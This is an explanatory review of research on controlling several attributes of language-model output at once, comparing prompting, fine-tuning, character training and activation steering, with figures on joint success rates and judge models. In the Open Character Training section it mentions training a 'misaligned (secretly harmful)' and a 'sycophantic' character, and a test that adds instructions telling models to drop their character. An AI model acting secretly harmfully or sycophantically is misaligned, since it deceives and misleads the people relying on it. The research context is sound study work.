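# Controlling several attributes of a language model's output at once: what instructions can do and where training is needed

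## What it means to control several attributes at once

Controlled text generation studies how to make a language model write text with chosen properties, such as a given length, tone, topic or point of view. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, picking each from a probability distribution that it learned from a large body of text. Control means shifting that distribution towards the desired text. A plain English instruction is often enough to control one property. Researchers disagree about what it takes to control several at once, especially when the combination is unusual or a property must be present to an exact degree.

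Suppose the manager of a block of flats types: "Write a notice to the tenants about the broken lift. Make it formal, under 80 words and mildly funny, and write it as the lift." An attribute is any property of a text that people can ask for and check, and this request names four: formality, length, humour and point of view. The word limit is also a constraint, a requirement that an answer either meets or fails. The other three become constraints once somebody decides what counts as meeting them, such as where "mildly funny" begins and ends.

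The number of requirements is one source of difficulty. A model that meets each of the four alone may miss one when they are combined, and four is not many. Companies that deploy a model usually give it standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the conversation. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports an average of 11.9 constraints per instruction in AgentIF, a test set that includes system prompts from real applications. The requirements also have to be met in the same text. A joke uses some of the limited number of words, so each added requirement leaves less room for the others. For this reason, Kutomanov objects to treating the number of instructions as a clean measure of load. The task itself gets harder as the list grows, so a falling score reflects both the harder task and the model's limits.

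"Mildly" raises a different problem because it specifies a degree. Setting an attribute to a chosen degree is called fine-grained control, and a model can lack this control even if it can switch humour on and off. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) tests fine-grained control by varying one quality, such as formality, while holding a second, such as assertiveness, at each of five levels. A related problem is the side effect, a change in an attribute that the user did not ask to change, as when the joke makes the notice chatty.

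A combination of attributes can also be rare, meaning that the attributes seldom occur together in training text, though each may be common alone. Researchers call such combinations "sparse". Formal notices are common and so are comic monologues by household objects, but few people have ever written a formal, slightly funny notice in the voice of a lift. Ficler and Goldberg (2017), in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, labelled 2.8 million sentences from film reviews with six attributes. The values they list allow 480 combinations, which would leave fewer than 6,000 sentences for each even if the sentences were evenly spread, and one more yes-or-no attribute would halve that. Real text is far from evenly spread. In the model answers that *APM* (2026) analyses, "formal", "dry" and "neutral" are at one end of a single statistical axis, with "enthusiastic"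 and "colloquial" at the other. This describes how models tend to write and doesn't measure training text, but it suggests which requests combine attributes that seldom occur together, such as formal and enthusiastic.

### How a model is steered

Prompting steers a model only through the text it receives, which includes the request, any examples and the system prompt. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so a user can change the target from one message to the next.

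Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the wanted output, adjusting its weights to make similar text more likely. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did this to OpenAI's GPT-3 with human-written demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Character training has the broader aim of giving the model lasting traits and values that it shows even when the prompt doesn't state them.

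Reinforcement learning has the model produce answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues scored the answers with a second model, which they had trained on people's rankings of answers. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a program scores the answers, for example by counting paragraphs.

An adapter is a small set of weights, usually LoRA (low-rank adaptation), that engineers add to a model and train while the model's original weights stay fixed. Engineers can store one adapter per attribute and swap or mix them. The adapter in *DIAL* (2026) takes in the instruction directly, whether or not the prompt also includes it, and a number sets the instruction's strength.

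Activation steering changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while producing each token. Researchers find a direction in those numbers that is associated with an attribute, such as formality, and add a multiple of it while the model writes. A larger multiple should produce more of the attribute, and a negative multiple should produce less.

### Counting successes

Two scores are in common use, and they can lie far apart. Take $m$ answers, each subject to $n$ constraints, and let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if answer $i$ meets constraint $j$ and 0 if it fails. Then

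$$\text{per-constraint rate} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}, \qquad \text{joint rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}.$$

The per-constraint success rate is the share of individual constraints that the answers meet. The joint success rate is the share of answers that meet every constraint, so an answer that misses even one counts as a failure. The manager needs the joint rate, because a notice that is formal, short and written as if by the lift, but not funny, doesn't meet the request.

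If a model meets each constraint with probability $p$ and failures are independent, it meets all $n$ with probability $p^n$. With ten constraints at 95% each, that probability is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, so about four answers in ten contain at least one failure. To meet all ten constraints 90% of the time, the model must meet each one with probability $0.9^{1/10}$, or about 99%.

| Each constraint met | All of 4 | All of 10 | All of 20 |
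|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 82% |

Multiplying the rates assumes that failures are independent. With ten constraints at 95%, the joint rate could be as high as 95% if all the failures fell in the same few answers, or as low as 50% if no two fell in the same one. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested the product rule on six models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, with up to ten compatible instructions about form. When they multiplied the rates at which a model met each instruction alone, the prediction for ten instructions was off from the true joint rate by 0.34 on average. When they multiplied the rates measured with all ten present, it was off by 0.02. So adding instructions lowers the rate for each one, but at those lower rates the failures behave almost as if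 they were independent. The 95% in the arithmetic above therefore has to be a rate measured with all the instructions present. These models date from 2024 and newer ones will have other rates, though the gap between the rate for each instruction and the joint rate follows from their definitions.

Averaging over attributes hides the same gap. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2025) asked Llama 2 70B Chat, a 2023 model, for text with a given sentiment on a given topic. Without examples in the prompt, the model got the sentiment right in 87.6% of texts and the topic right in 55.7%. Earlier papers would typically have reported the mean, about 72%, but the model got both attributes right in 48.4% of texts, within half a point of the product of the two rates.

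### Who or what checks the answer

A program can check the word limit on the lift notice instantly and gives the same result every time. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a widely used test built from 25 types of instruction that code can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. The test leaves out requests like "write with a funny tone" because there is no clear standard for judging them. Code can still misjudge an answer. If an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, a plain text match records a failure. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a looser score that strips markup and opening or closing lines before checking, but this can pass answers that should fail, such as one that is over its word limit until its first line is removed.

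Scoring formality, humour and point of view requires interpreting the text, so researchers mostly use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's output. Judge models are inexpensive but bad at counting. Harada and colleagues report that, on ten checkable instructions at once, GPT-4o as judge put the joint success rate at 0.657, while a program found 0.213. Judge models are particularly weak on length. In *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), judge models working alone agreed with people on length constraints at a kappa below 0.50 (kappa is agreement corrected for chance; 1 is perfect), while short scripts written for the purpose reached 1.00. Stronger judges may count better, but there is little reason to use them for counting when a script can do it.

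Judges come closer to human ratings on meaning, but they still don't match them. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), two expert annotators agreed with each other at 0.94, while the judge, GPT-4o mini, reached 0.82 with one of them. Some of the errors follow a pattern. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a model told to "explain a belief" gave a dictionary-style definition of the word. The judge accepted continuations of this sort, but human raters marked them as poor instruction following. A judge's errors can be measured before it is used. For *SEQUOR* (2026), a test of long conversations, researchers had models write one answer meant to satisfy each of 500 constraints and one meant to violate it, then counted how often candidate judges could tell them apart. According to Kutomanov, the judge used for the published scores rejected 11.5% of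 the correct answers, which is about as large as the drop the test found over 50 turns with a single constraint. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) found that a judge's overall score can hide large differences between constraints, which is a reason to test the judge separately on each attribute it will score.

Human readers are the final authority on whether a notice is funny, but they are slow and expensive, and how much they disagree depends on the question. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people compared two answers. They all agreed that one was warmer and the other more direct, but only four of the seven preferred the more direct answer overall. Of 21 judge models, 15 preferred the warmer one. This is only one case, and the warmer answer was cut off in the source data, but it supports asking people about each attribute separately, since an overall preference also depends on how much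 weight they give each attribute.

Systems can use checks to choose outputs as well as grade them. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates N answers and keeps the one the check scores highest, so any fault in the check directly affects the text the user sees.

### From control codes to plain instructions

Before 2022, researchers mostly built control into training or intervened in decoding, the step at which a model picks each token. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained the 1.63-billion-parameter model in *CTRL* on texts that each began with a control code, a label such as "Reviews" or "Horror". The model learned $p(x|c)$, the probability of text $x$ given code $c$. Users could chain codes, but only from a list fixed in advance. The team also tried mixtures such as a politics forum's code with an opening in French, a pairing they had not found in the training data. In *Plug and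 Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) kept the language model, GPT-2, unchanged and attached small classifiers that estimate $p(a|x)$, the probability that text $x$ has attribute $a$. Since $p(x|a) \propto p(x)\,p(a|x)$, they could steer the text by adjusting the model's activations at every step to raise the classifier score, while a second term kept the text close to what the unmodified model would write. Each classifier had its own strength setting, and several could act together. The method was a forerunner of activation steering. Later systems such as FUDGE and DExperts used classifiers or small helper models to reweight the candidate tokens directly.

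Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks that each come with a written instruction, made many of these methods seem unnecessary. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained to follow instructions over those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. Two years later, Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, compared the old methods with simple prompts. Using the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, prompting scored 8.11 out of 10 for positive sentiment with paid raters, against 7.49 for FUDGE and 8.04 for text that Ashok wrote. Prompting did worse on structure, such as an exact number of words. It also did not always do better when two attributes had to be controlled at once. In the sentiment-and-topic test by Lorandi and Belz, a method that attaches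 trained prefixes to the much smaller GPT-2 got both right in 53.9% of texts, compared with 48.4% for prompted Llama 2. Both prompted models are several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of what prompting can do today.

### Where the disagreement lies

One view is that instructions are enough, because a capable model will meet a clear request, perhaps after a chance to check its draft. A second is that rare or exact combinations need training on examples, because a prompt can only elicit what the model already does well. A third is that each attribute should have its own control, built as an adapter or a steering direction, and that these controls should be combined inside the model.

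In *From Instruction to Output*, a survey of prompting, Zaib and Alhazmi (2026) describe prompting as fast and flexible but say fine-tuning gives more consistent results, though it needs more data and computing. They also write that prompts for several attributes often favour one over another. The largest dispute is whether this is a lasting limit or a weakness of the models tested so far. The answer depends on how quickly models get better at producing all the requested attributes together as they become stronger and check their own work. The case for training depends on whether a model that has seen formal text and funny text, but seldom text that is both, learns to combine them. Ficler and Goldberg (2017) reported some success with unseen combinations, using a small network and film reviews. The third view depends on whether separately built controls still work when used together, and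 whether turning one up leaves the other attributes where the user set them.

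## The case for relying on instructions

With prompting, the manager with the broken lift can name all four attributes in one sentence and swap "mildly funny" for "completely serious" in the next message. Training an adapter for each attribute requires collecting examples of it, paying for the training and having access to the model's weights, which the developers of the leading commercial models do not release. Activation steering needs the same access. The number of combinations also grows much faster than the number of attributes. Nobody is likely to gather good examples of all 480 combinations of Ficler and Goldberg's six attributes, but a user can describe any one of them in a line.

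There is also reason to expect prompts to work well, because developers have already trained chat models on a great many written requests, and a prompt draws on that training. A separate control has to learn its attribute from whatever dataset its builder can put together.

### Comparisons with training and steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning and activation steering on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each test covered 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The fine-tuning methods trained on 72 answers per concept, which GPT-4o mini wrote to include the concept. Most of the steering methods also used 72 ordinary answers for contrast. For prompting, a language model turned the concept's name into an instruction, which the researchers placed before the user's request.

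Each method then answered ten everyday requests per concept. Where a method had a strength setting, the researchers chose it on five of the requests and scored the other five. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), for how well the answer fitted the request ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

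which is 0 if any of the ratings is 0. A method therefore can't win by filling an answer with bridges and ignoring the question.

| Method | How it controls the model | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An instruction before the request | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tuning that learns a small edit to the activations | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | Training of all the weights | 0.68 | – |
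| LoRA | A trained adapter | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | A learned steering direction | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | Average activations with the concept minus those without it | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | A direction from a ready-made dictionary | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Averaged over both models, prompting came first with 0.89 and LoReFT second with 0.74. The two methods tied on the smaller model, so the whole lead comes from the larger one. Moving to 9 billion parameters raised prompting's score by 0.36 and LoReFT's by 0.06, and slightly lowered LoRA's. If that pattern held for much larger models, it would be a strong argument for instructions, but two models from one family are weak evidence for a trend. Seventy-two examples are also little training data, and a prompted GPT-4o mini wrote them, so the fine-tuned models were learning to imitate a stronger model following instructions.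 Prompting's average score was also less than half of the maximum.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) responds to the poor results of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a mixture of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. Each feature has a direction that researchers can use for steering, but someone has to identify what the feature represents. Wu and colleagues used labels that a language model had written. Jørgensen and Hansen made new labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts. They measured how often each feature was active in each post, matched features to the tags they predicted best, and kept up to 50 matches per forum, dropping rare tags and features that seemed to have little influence on the output. They also used sparser autoencoders and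 different layers of Gemma-2 9B, and held the chosen feature at a fixed value instead of adding a direction, as Wu and colleagues had. Finally, they set the strength separately for each feature. They present this as a departure from *AxBench*, but Wu and colleagues also report choosing a strength for each concept.

With these changes, the autoencoders came close to the LoRA score for several forums. They still did not outperform prompting, which also improved with the clearer labels, although the reply's full title says that they "*can* outperform simple baselines". Most of the remaining gap came from steered answers losing points for fluency or for fit to the request, rather than for how well they expressed the concept, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model. They also tested features that had passed their filter, whereas a user wants whichever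 attribute the task calls for. They reasonably object that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train these models to respond to prompts. That matters when comparing research methods, but it also gives users a reason to choose prompting.

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained a steering method to reproduce the changes that a successful prompt makes to a model's activations. These changes are strong at some tokens and almost absent at others. They report that the method compares favourably with prompting on *AxBench*. But it needs a working prompt to learn from, so this result hardly shows that prompts are unnecessary.

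*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of where prompting has the advantage. It tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma-2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, on language features, sentiment and personality. Each target came at three levels of detail. For enthusiasm, the broad level asked for high enthusiasm, the middle level for celebratory emphasis, and the narrowest for the word "hooray". A judge model scored answers from 0 to 4 on the same three qualities as in *AxBench*. Over all levels, Gemma scored 3.10 with a plain prompt and 2.56 with the best steering method. On the broad targets, averaging the published scores over the three subjects gives 2.96 for the prompt and 3.02 for steering, and the other two models were also nearly tied. On the narrowest targets, prompting scored 3.12 and steering 1.92, which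 is unsurprising because a prompt can ask for a particular word directly. Formality and humour are more like the broad targets, where a plain prompt had no clear lead.

Both benchmarks also set only one concept at a time, so the manager can't learn from them how often a prompt gets formality, length, humour and point of view right in the same notice. Harada and colleagues found that success rates for single instructions badly overestimate success with ten, and *AxBench* doesn't rule out the same loss for style. Outsiders also can't repeat these comparisons on the leading closed models, because the steering methods need access to the model's activations. The results do support the claim that, on small models from 2024, a user who wants one attribute and can describe it loses little by relying on a prompt.

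### Asking for a degree in numbers

An instruction can specify how strongly a model should show an attribute, as well as which attribute to show. In *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, Cho and Cheong (2025) used prompts that assigned models a score out of 100 for each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The prompts also defined each trait and described the associated behaviour. The researchers moved one trait through ten values from 0 to 90, held the other four at 50, and had the model fill in two standard personality questionnaires at each step.

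They tested Llama 3 8B, Phi-4 14B and a Mistral model with three versions of the prompt. Of the 90 correlations they report between the requested score and the questionnaire score, 74 are above 0.85. For Phi-4 with the simplest prompt, the correlations on the longer questionnaire run from 0.94 to 0.99. Llama was less dependable, with a correlation of −0.24 for openness under one prompt and 0.03 for conscientiousness under another. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025) simply told models to act out a high or low level of a trait and found none that did so consistently across the traits, so wording evidently matters. Still, on these figures, Phi-4 users seem able to adjust each of the five traits through the prompt.

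A correlation near 1 means that the two scores rise together in a straight line, but a request for 70 need not produce 70. A model whose scores only moved from 45 to 55 could also reach 0.99. The more serious objection is that a questionnaire records how a model describes itself, which may have little to do with how it writes. If the prompt describes the character as outgoing and the questionnaire asks whether it is outgoing, the model can answer yes without changing anything else. *The Personality Trap* (2026) has this circularity. Its models wrote character descriptions from questionnaire profiles, and the descriptions closely mirrored some of the questionnaire's items, so it is unsurprising that the same questionnaire then recovered roughly the same profiles.

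Several studies have compared self-description with behaviour:

- Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, set questionnaire answers against human ratings of 2,500 open-ended responses. The average correlation was 0.09. Verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40. This was a comparison between models as they normally behave, with no attempt to change them by prompting.
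- Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, did prompt for a change, in 12 models that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When told to be agreeable, the models reported much more agreeableness (a regression coefficient of 3.95), but they were no more likely to give way when a user disagreed with them about a moral dilemma (0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero).
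- *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) looked at the probabilities that models assign to text. Giving a model a demographic persona moved its questionnaire answers in the expected direction, while the probabilities moved in no coherent direction.

The result on agreeableness is weaker evidence about style than it looks, since a writer can be warm and still refuse to change their mind. Cho and Cheong's test on dialogue is more relevant. They gave pairs of simulated speakers random values on all five traits, let each pair talk for 20 turns, and asked judge models which speaker showed more of a given trait, or whether the two were similar. The judges were right 35% to 47% of the time, and guessing would be right a third of the time. The test probably understates what the prompts achieved, because some pairs must have had nearly equal values, which would be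 hard to tell apart even if control were perfect. Even so, it shows much weaker control than the correlations suggest.

The dialogue test also set all five traits at once, as a real request would. Cho and Cheong did the same when they copied the trait scores of 17 graduate students into prompts and had the resulting characters take the questionnaire. The characters' typical error was about 1.8 points, against roughly 2.0 for random profiles. Part of that error may come from the scale, because this measure, unlike a correlation, increases when a model ranks the values correctly but answers too high or too low. Either way, good control of one trait with the others held at 50 did not lead to an accurate profile when all five were set.

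I don't think the objection applies to prompting in general. In *AxBench* and in Xu and colleagues' comparison, judges scored the text itself, and prompts clearly changed how the models wrote, including on personality. But we lack good evidence that a number in a prompt changes the writing by the requested amount.

### Whether users can say what they want

Even a model that follows instructions perfectly depends on the user to write them. The manager may know the right notice on sight and have no idea how to ask for it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate what a model is able to produce from what people can get out of it. Let $r(x)$ be the value of an output $x$ to a particular user. Write $r^*$ for the value of the best output imaginable, $r^*_m$ for the best that model $m$ can produce, and $h$ for the output the user ends up with. The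 user's total shortfall is then

$$r^* - r(h) = \underbrace{(r^* - r^*_m)}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{(r^*_m - r(h))}_{\text{steerability gap}}.$$

The two gaps are usually hard to tell apart, because only the user knows exactly what they had in mind. Vafa and colleagues avoided this problem by taking an output from a model and asking people to make the same model reproduce it. The model can produce the target, so any shortfall is part of the steerability gap.

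Most of their data comes from ten image generators. Participants had five attempts at each of 554 target images, and other people rated the results unsatisfactory 60% of the time. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first in 62% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Much of that improvement came from having several tries, since a language model that reworded the participants' first prompts without seeing the target or the results achieved about half as much.

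The text experiment used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini models. A model rewrote a news headline in a particular style and tone. Participants saw the original and the rewrite, and had five attempts to prompt the model to reproduce the rewrite without using any of its new words. Across 118 headlines, raters were "very satisfied" with about 18% of the results. The last attempt was closer to the rewrite than the first only 47% of the time, so rewording the prompt did not help on average.

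This is a harsher test than everyday use. The manager would accept any of many good notices, can use any words, and doesn't mind that the same prompt gives a different text each time. The 18% therefore doesn't estimate how often ordinary requests succeed. The lack of improvement over five attempts is more worrying for the case for prompting, because people who get a disappointing answer are usually told to rephrase and try again.

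Some of the failures come from the models rather than the users. In the image study, raters judged 54% of the first prompts to be a better description of the target than of the picture the model made. In those cases the user had described the target adequately and the model had not followed the description, a failure that better models should reduce. People may also be better at choosing than at describing. When participants using Stable Diffusion 1.4 could pick from image variations suggested by a trained system, their results improved more than twice as much as when they reworded prompts. A user of a language model can ask for several drafts and pick the closest, though Vafa and colleagues did not test this for text.

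### Examples and long prompts

Users who can't describe a style can also paste in a sample of it, which can convey sentence length, vocabulary and type of joke. When Xu and colleagues added three worked examples to the prompt, each with one answer that fitted the target and one that didn't, the average score rose from 2.90 to 3.35 for Llama and from 2.90 to 3.24 for Qwen, but barely changed for Gemma.

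However, samples of a style do not always work better than descriptions of it. Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, trained a system that reads a text and writes an instruction for producing more text in the same style. They started with 1,010 style features, such as using antithesis or poetic language, and had three open models answer questions under instructions that combined one to ten of these features. A separate network turned each answer into a style vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts in similar styles. The system learned to reconstruct the instruction from the vector.

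The researchers gave these recovered instructions to Ministral 8B and compared its output with what it wrote when the prompt contained the sample itself. The instructions brought the style closer to the sample, by 12.9% for samples written by a language model and by 26.1% for samples written by people. The researchers measured closeness with the style vector that the system had trained on, but two other measures of style gave the same overall result. So a written description can convey a style, at least to a small model that may be poor at imitating samples.

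Finding the description is the difficult part. When Ministral 8B described the samples in its own words, its descriptions matched the original instructions less well than instructions drawn at random from the dataset. The random instructions had the advantage of sharing the dataset's stock phrasing, but the result is still poor and suggests that asking a small model to describe a style is not reliable. Although the model that wrote the final text needed no extra training, the successful descriptions came from a system that did, so the evidence that instructions suffice is mixed.

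Samples have limits too. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave models five pieces of writing by an ordinary author and a summary of what to write next, and found that they still struggled to imitate the author's style. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues had nine newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, play the controller in a transcript of a real flight. Adding the transcript of a different flight to the prompt made eight models' replies more similar to the real controller's. The gain was small, 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures shared words in the same order, and a judge model's quality ratings did not improve significantly. The example helped the models sound like a controller but did not help them give the right instruction. That failing is serious in aviation but matters less to someone who mainly wants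 to control style.

The same study gives a reason to avoid very long prompts. Ghazanfari and colleagues wrote five prompts, ranging from a bare statement of the role to a detailed rulebook. After a pilot reviewed the mistakes that models made with the shorter prompts, the researchers turned those mistakes into explicit prohibitions. With the example transcript included, the three lightest prompts all scored about 0.24 for similarity and the longest scored 0.16. Under the longest prompt, models tended to answer "Roger" when the pilot needed a proper instruction. Each "Roger" then became part of the conversation and made another more likely. When the researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with the real controller's, the longest prompt's score rose to 0.22.

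A one-off notice would avoid most of that damage, because there are no earlier replies to copy. A company's chatbot would still be affected, and its system prompt may well have grown in the same way, with a new rule after each complaint. The study doesn't show how many rules are too many, because the longest prompt differed from the others in content as well as length. Its additions were mostly cautious and may have discouraged the models from committing to an answer.

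### What this position predicts for combined attributes

If instructions are enough, a model that can write formally, briefly and with mild humour should be able to do all three at once whenever the requests are compatible. Small models will probably fall somewhat short, but the shortfall should shrink as models get better at following instructions. A rare combination should be only slightly harder than a common one, because the model only has to interpret each part of the request and needn't have been trained on the parts together. If a first attempt fails, a clearer description, an example or choosing among several drafts should fix most of the problem.

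Rare combinations are the hardest case for this view, because they weaken the advice to use examples. The manager is unlikely to have a formal and slightly funny notice by a lift to paste in. The manager can supply a formal notice and a separate comic monologue and ask the model to combine them, but the result then depends on whether the model can do so. Exact degrees are also a problem, because the questionnaire results provide little evidence about writing. Supporters of this view have to predict that a user can convey "mildly" in some other way, perhaps with one sample that is too funny and another that isn't funny enough.

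The strongest evidence against relying on instructions would be a capable model that repeatedly fails to produce a combination of attributes despite a clear prompt, suitable examples and several drafts, then produces it reliably after training. A low score from a prompt alone would be inconclusive, since the prompt could be poorly worded.

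## The case for training the model on examples

An instruction lists attributes without specifying how to combine them. For example, "Formal, under 80 words and mildly funny" doesn't specify whether the joke in a notice should take up a sentence or a single word, or whether it may come before the safety information. A finished notice shows both, and a set of them also shows how much humour counts as "mild". Users often can't put these preferences into words, as the headline experiment by Vafa and colleagues showed.

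A user can paste examples into the prompt, but every request has to include them, and other instructions, documents and earlier messages can weaken their effect. Training stores the examples' shared features in the model's weights. If the company that runs the flats wants every notice to be courteous and dry, it can train a model to write that way by default, so the manager only has to describe the problem with the lift. The style should also last better through a long conversation, because it doesn't depend on a sentence thousands of words earlier.

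Training requires good examples, and researchers often have a prompted model write them, as in *AxBench*. Training then relies on prompting, the method that supporters of training want to improve on.

### How Open Character Training works

The first public recipe for character training came from Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*. They trained eleven characters: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, loving, "flourishing" (candid and concerned with the good of humanity) and misaligned (secretly harmful). Each is a bundle of attributes. The nonchalant character, for example, is calm, gives simple advice and plays down problems. The researchers trained every character into Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B in five steps:

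1. People write a constitution, a list of about ten statements in the first person. In one of them, the humorous character says it is "not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. A stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, acts as the teacher. It has the constitution in its system prompt and answers a large set of questions in character. The student, which is the model in training, answers the same questions without the constitution. Each question now has a preferred answer (the teacher's) and a rejected one (the student's).
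3. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains an adapter on these pairs, so that the student answers more like the teacher.
4. The student then writes about itself. It responds 1,000 times to each of ten prompts, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself.
5. Supervised fine-tuning on these 12,000 texts trains a second adapter, which the researchers merge with the first. The finished model needs no constitution in its prompt.

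For a question $x$ with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the student before training, $\pi_\theta$ is the student as it changes, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls when the teacher's answer gains probability relative to the student's own. Maiya and colleagues added one term that rewards imitating the teacher's answers directly and another that discourages large departures from the original model.

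The self-descriptions in step 4 add details missing from the constitution. In the nonchalant Llama's self-descriptions, for instance, its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Maiya and colleagues suspect that such details help the model learn the character as a whole, but they did not vary the amount or kind of self-description to find out why the step works.

### Trained characters against prompted and steered ones

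Maiya and colleagues tested how firmly each method had fixed a character by adding instructions to 500 prompts that told the model to drop the character, for example by ignoring role-play and answering naturally. A small classifier then predicted which of the eleven characters had produced each answer. They scored the predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when the classifier misses a character and when it picks the wrong one. Models given the character only in a system prompt often went back to sounding like a standard assistant. Activation steering held up well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Training had the highest average F1 across the three models.

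In a second test, the original model gave the first reply in its ordinary voice, and the trained model took over when the user said "Tell me more". The researchers also had a judge model compare the coherence of answers from the different methods.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 in the second reply, preference training only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| F1 in the second reply, full training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
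| Full training judged more coherent than prompting | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| Full training judged more coherent than steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |

The coherence results deserve some suspicion because the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, was also the teacher that the students had learned to imitate. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity and call for human raters. Training's lead over prompting on Gemma is also about the size of its standard error. The researchers say that Gemma exaggerates less than the other two models when a prompt gives it a character. If so, newer models that can play a role with restraint may gain little coherence from training.

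The test with instructions to drop the act has a different problem: resisting the user isn't always desirable. A company may want its assistant to stay in character whatever users type, but the manager, who wants "mildly funny" today and "completely serious" after an accident, needs a model that changes when told to. For the manager, a trained style that ignores such instructions would be worse than a prompted style that they can change.

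Training left general ability mostly intact. With the loving and flourishing characters, however, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to about 47% or 48%, while its score on a reasoning test rose by more than ten points. The TruthfulQA drop is an exception to Maiya and colleagues' description of the misaligned character as the only source of notable losses on standard benchmarks. Either change would be a side effect for a company that only wanted a gentler tone.

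### How prompted requirements fade

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One suggested cause is that a model spreads its attention over all the text so far, and the system prompt makes up a smaller part of that text as the conversation grows. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that as dialogues went on, models with a prompted persona gave questionnaire answers that were less like the persona's and more like those they gave with no persona. The models moved back towards the behaviour they had learned in training, which is a good reason to train a model in any style that needs to last.

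The most detailed figures come from *SEQUOR*, which contains 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. Its constraints come from real users' requests, such as "All responses must be snarky". *SEQUOR* tested eleven models and measured the joint success rate at each turn for the constraints in force at that point. The table shows how far that rate fell between the first turn and the last.

| Constraints | Average of 11 models | Best model (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) |
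|---|---|---|
| One, from the first turn | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three, from the first turn | 38% | 25% |
| Up to three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |

The fall given in the paper's abstract, more than 11% with one constraint, is close to the best model's and much smaller than the average fall. The judge model rejects some correct answers, but this probably doesn't explain the fall, since the same judge scored the first and last turns.

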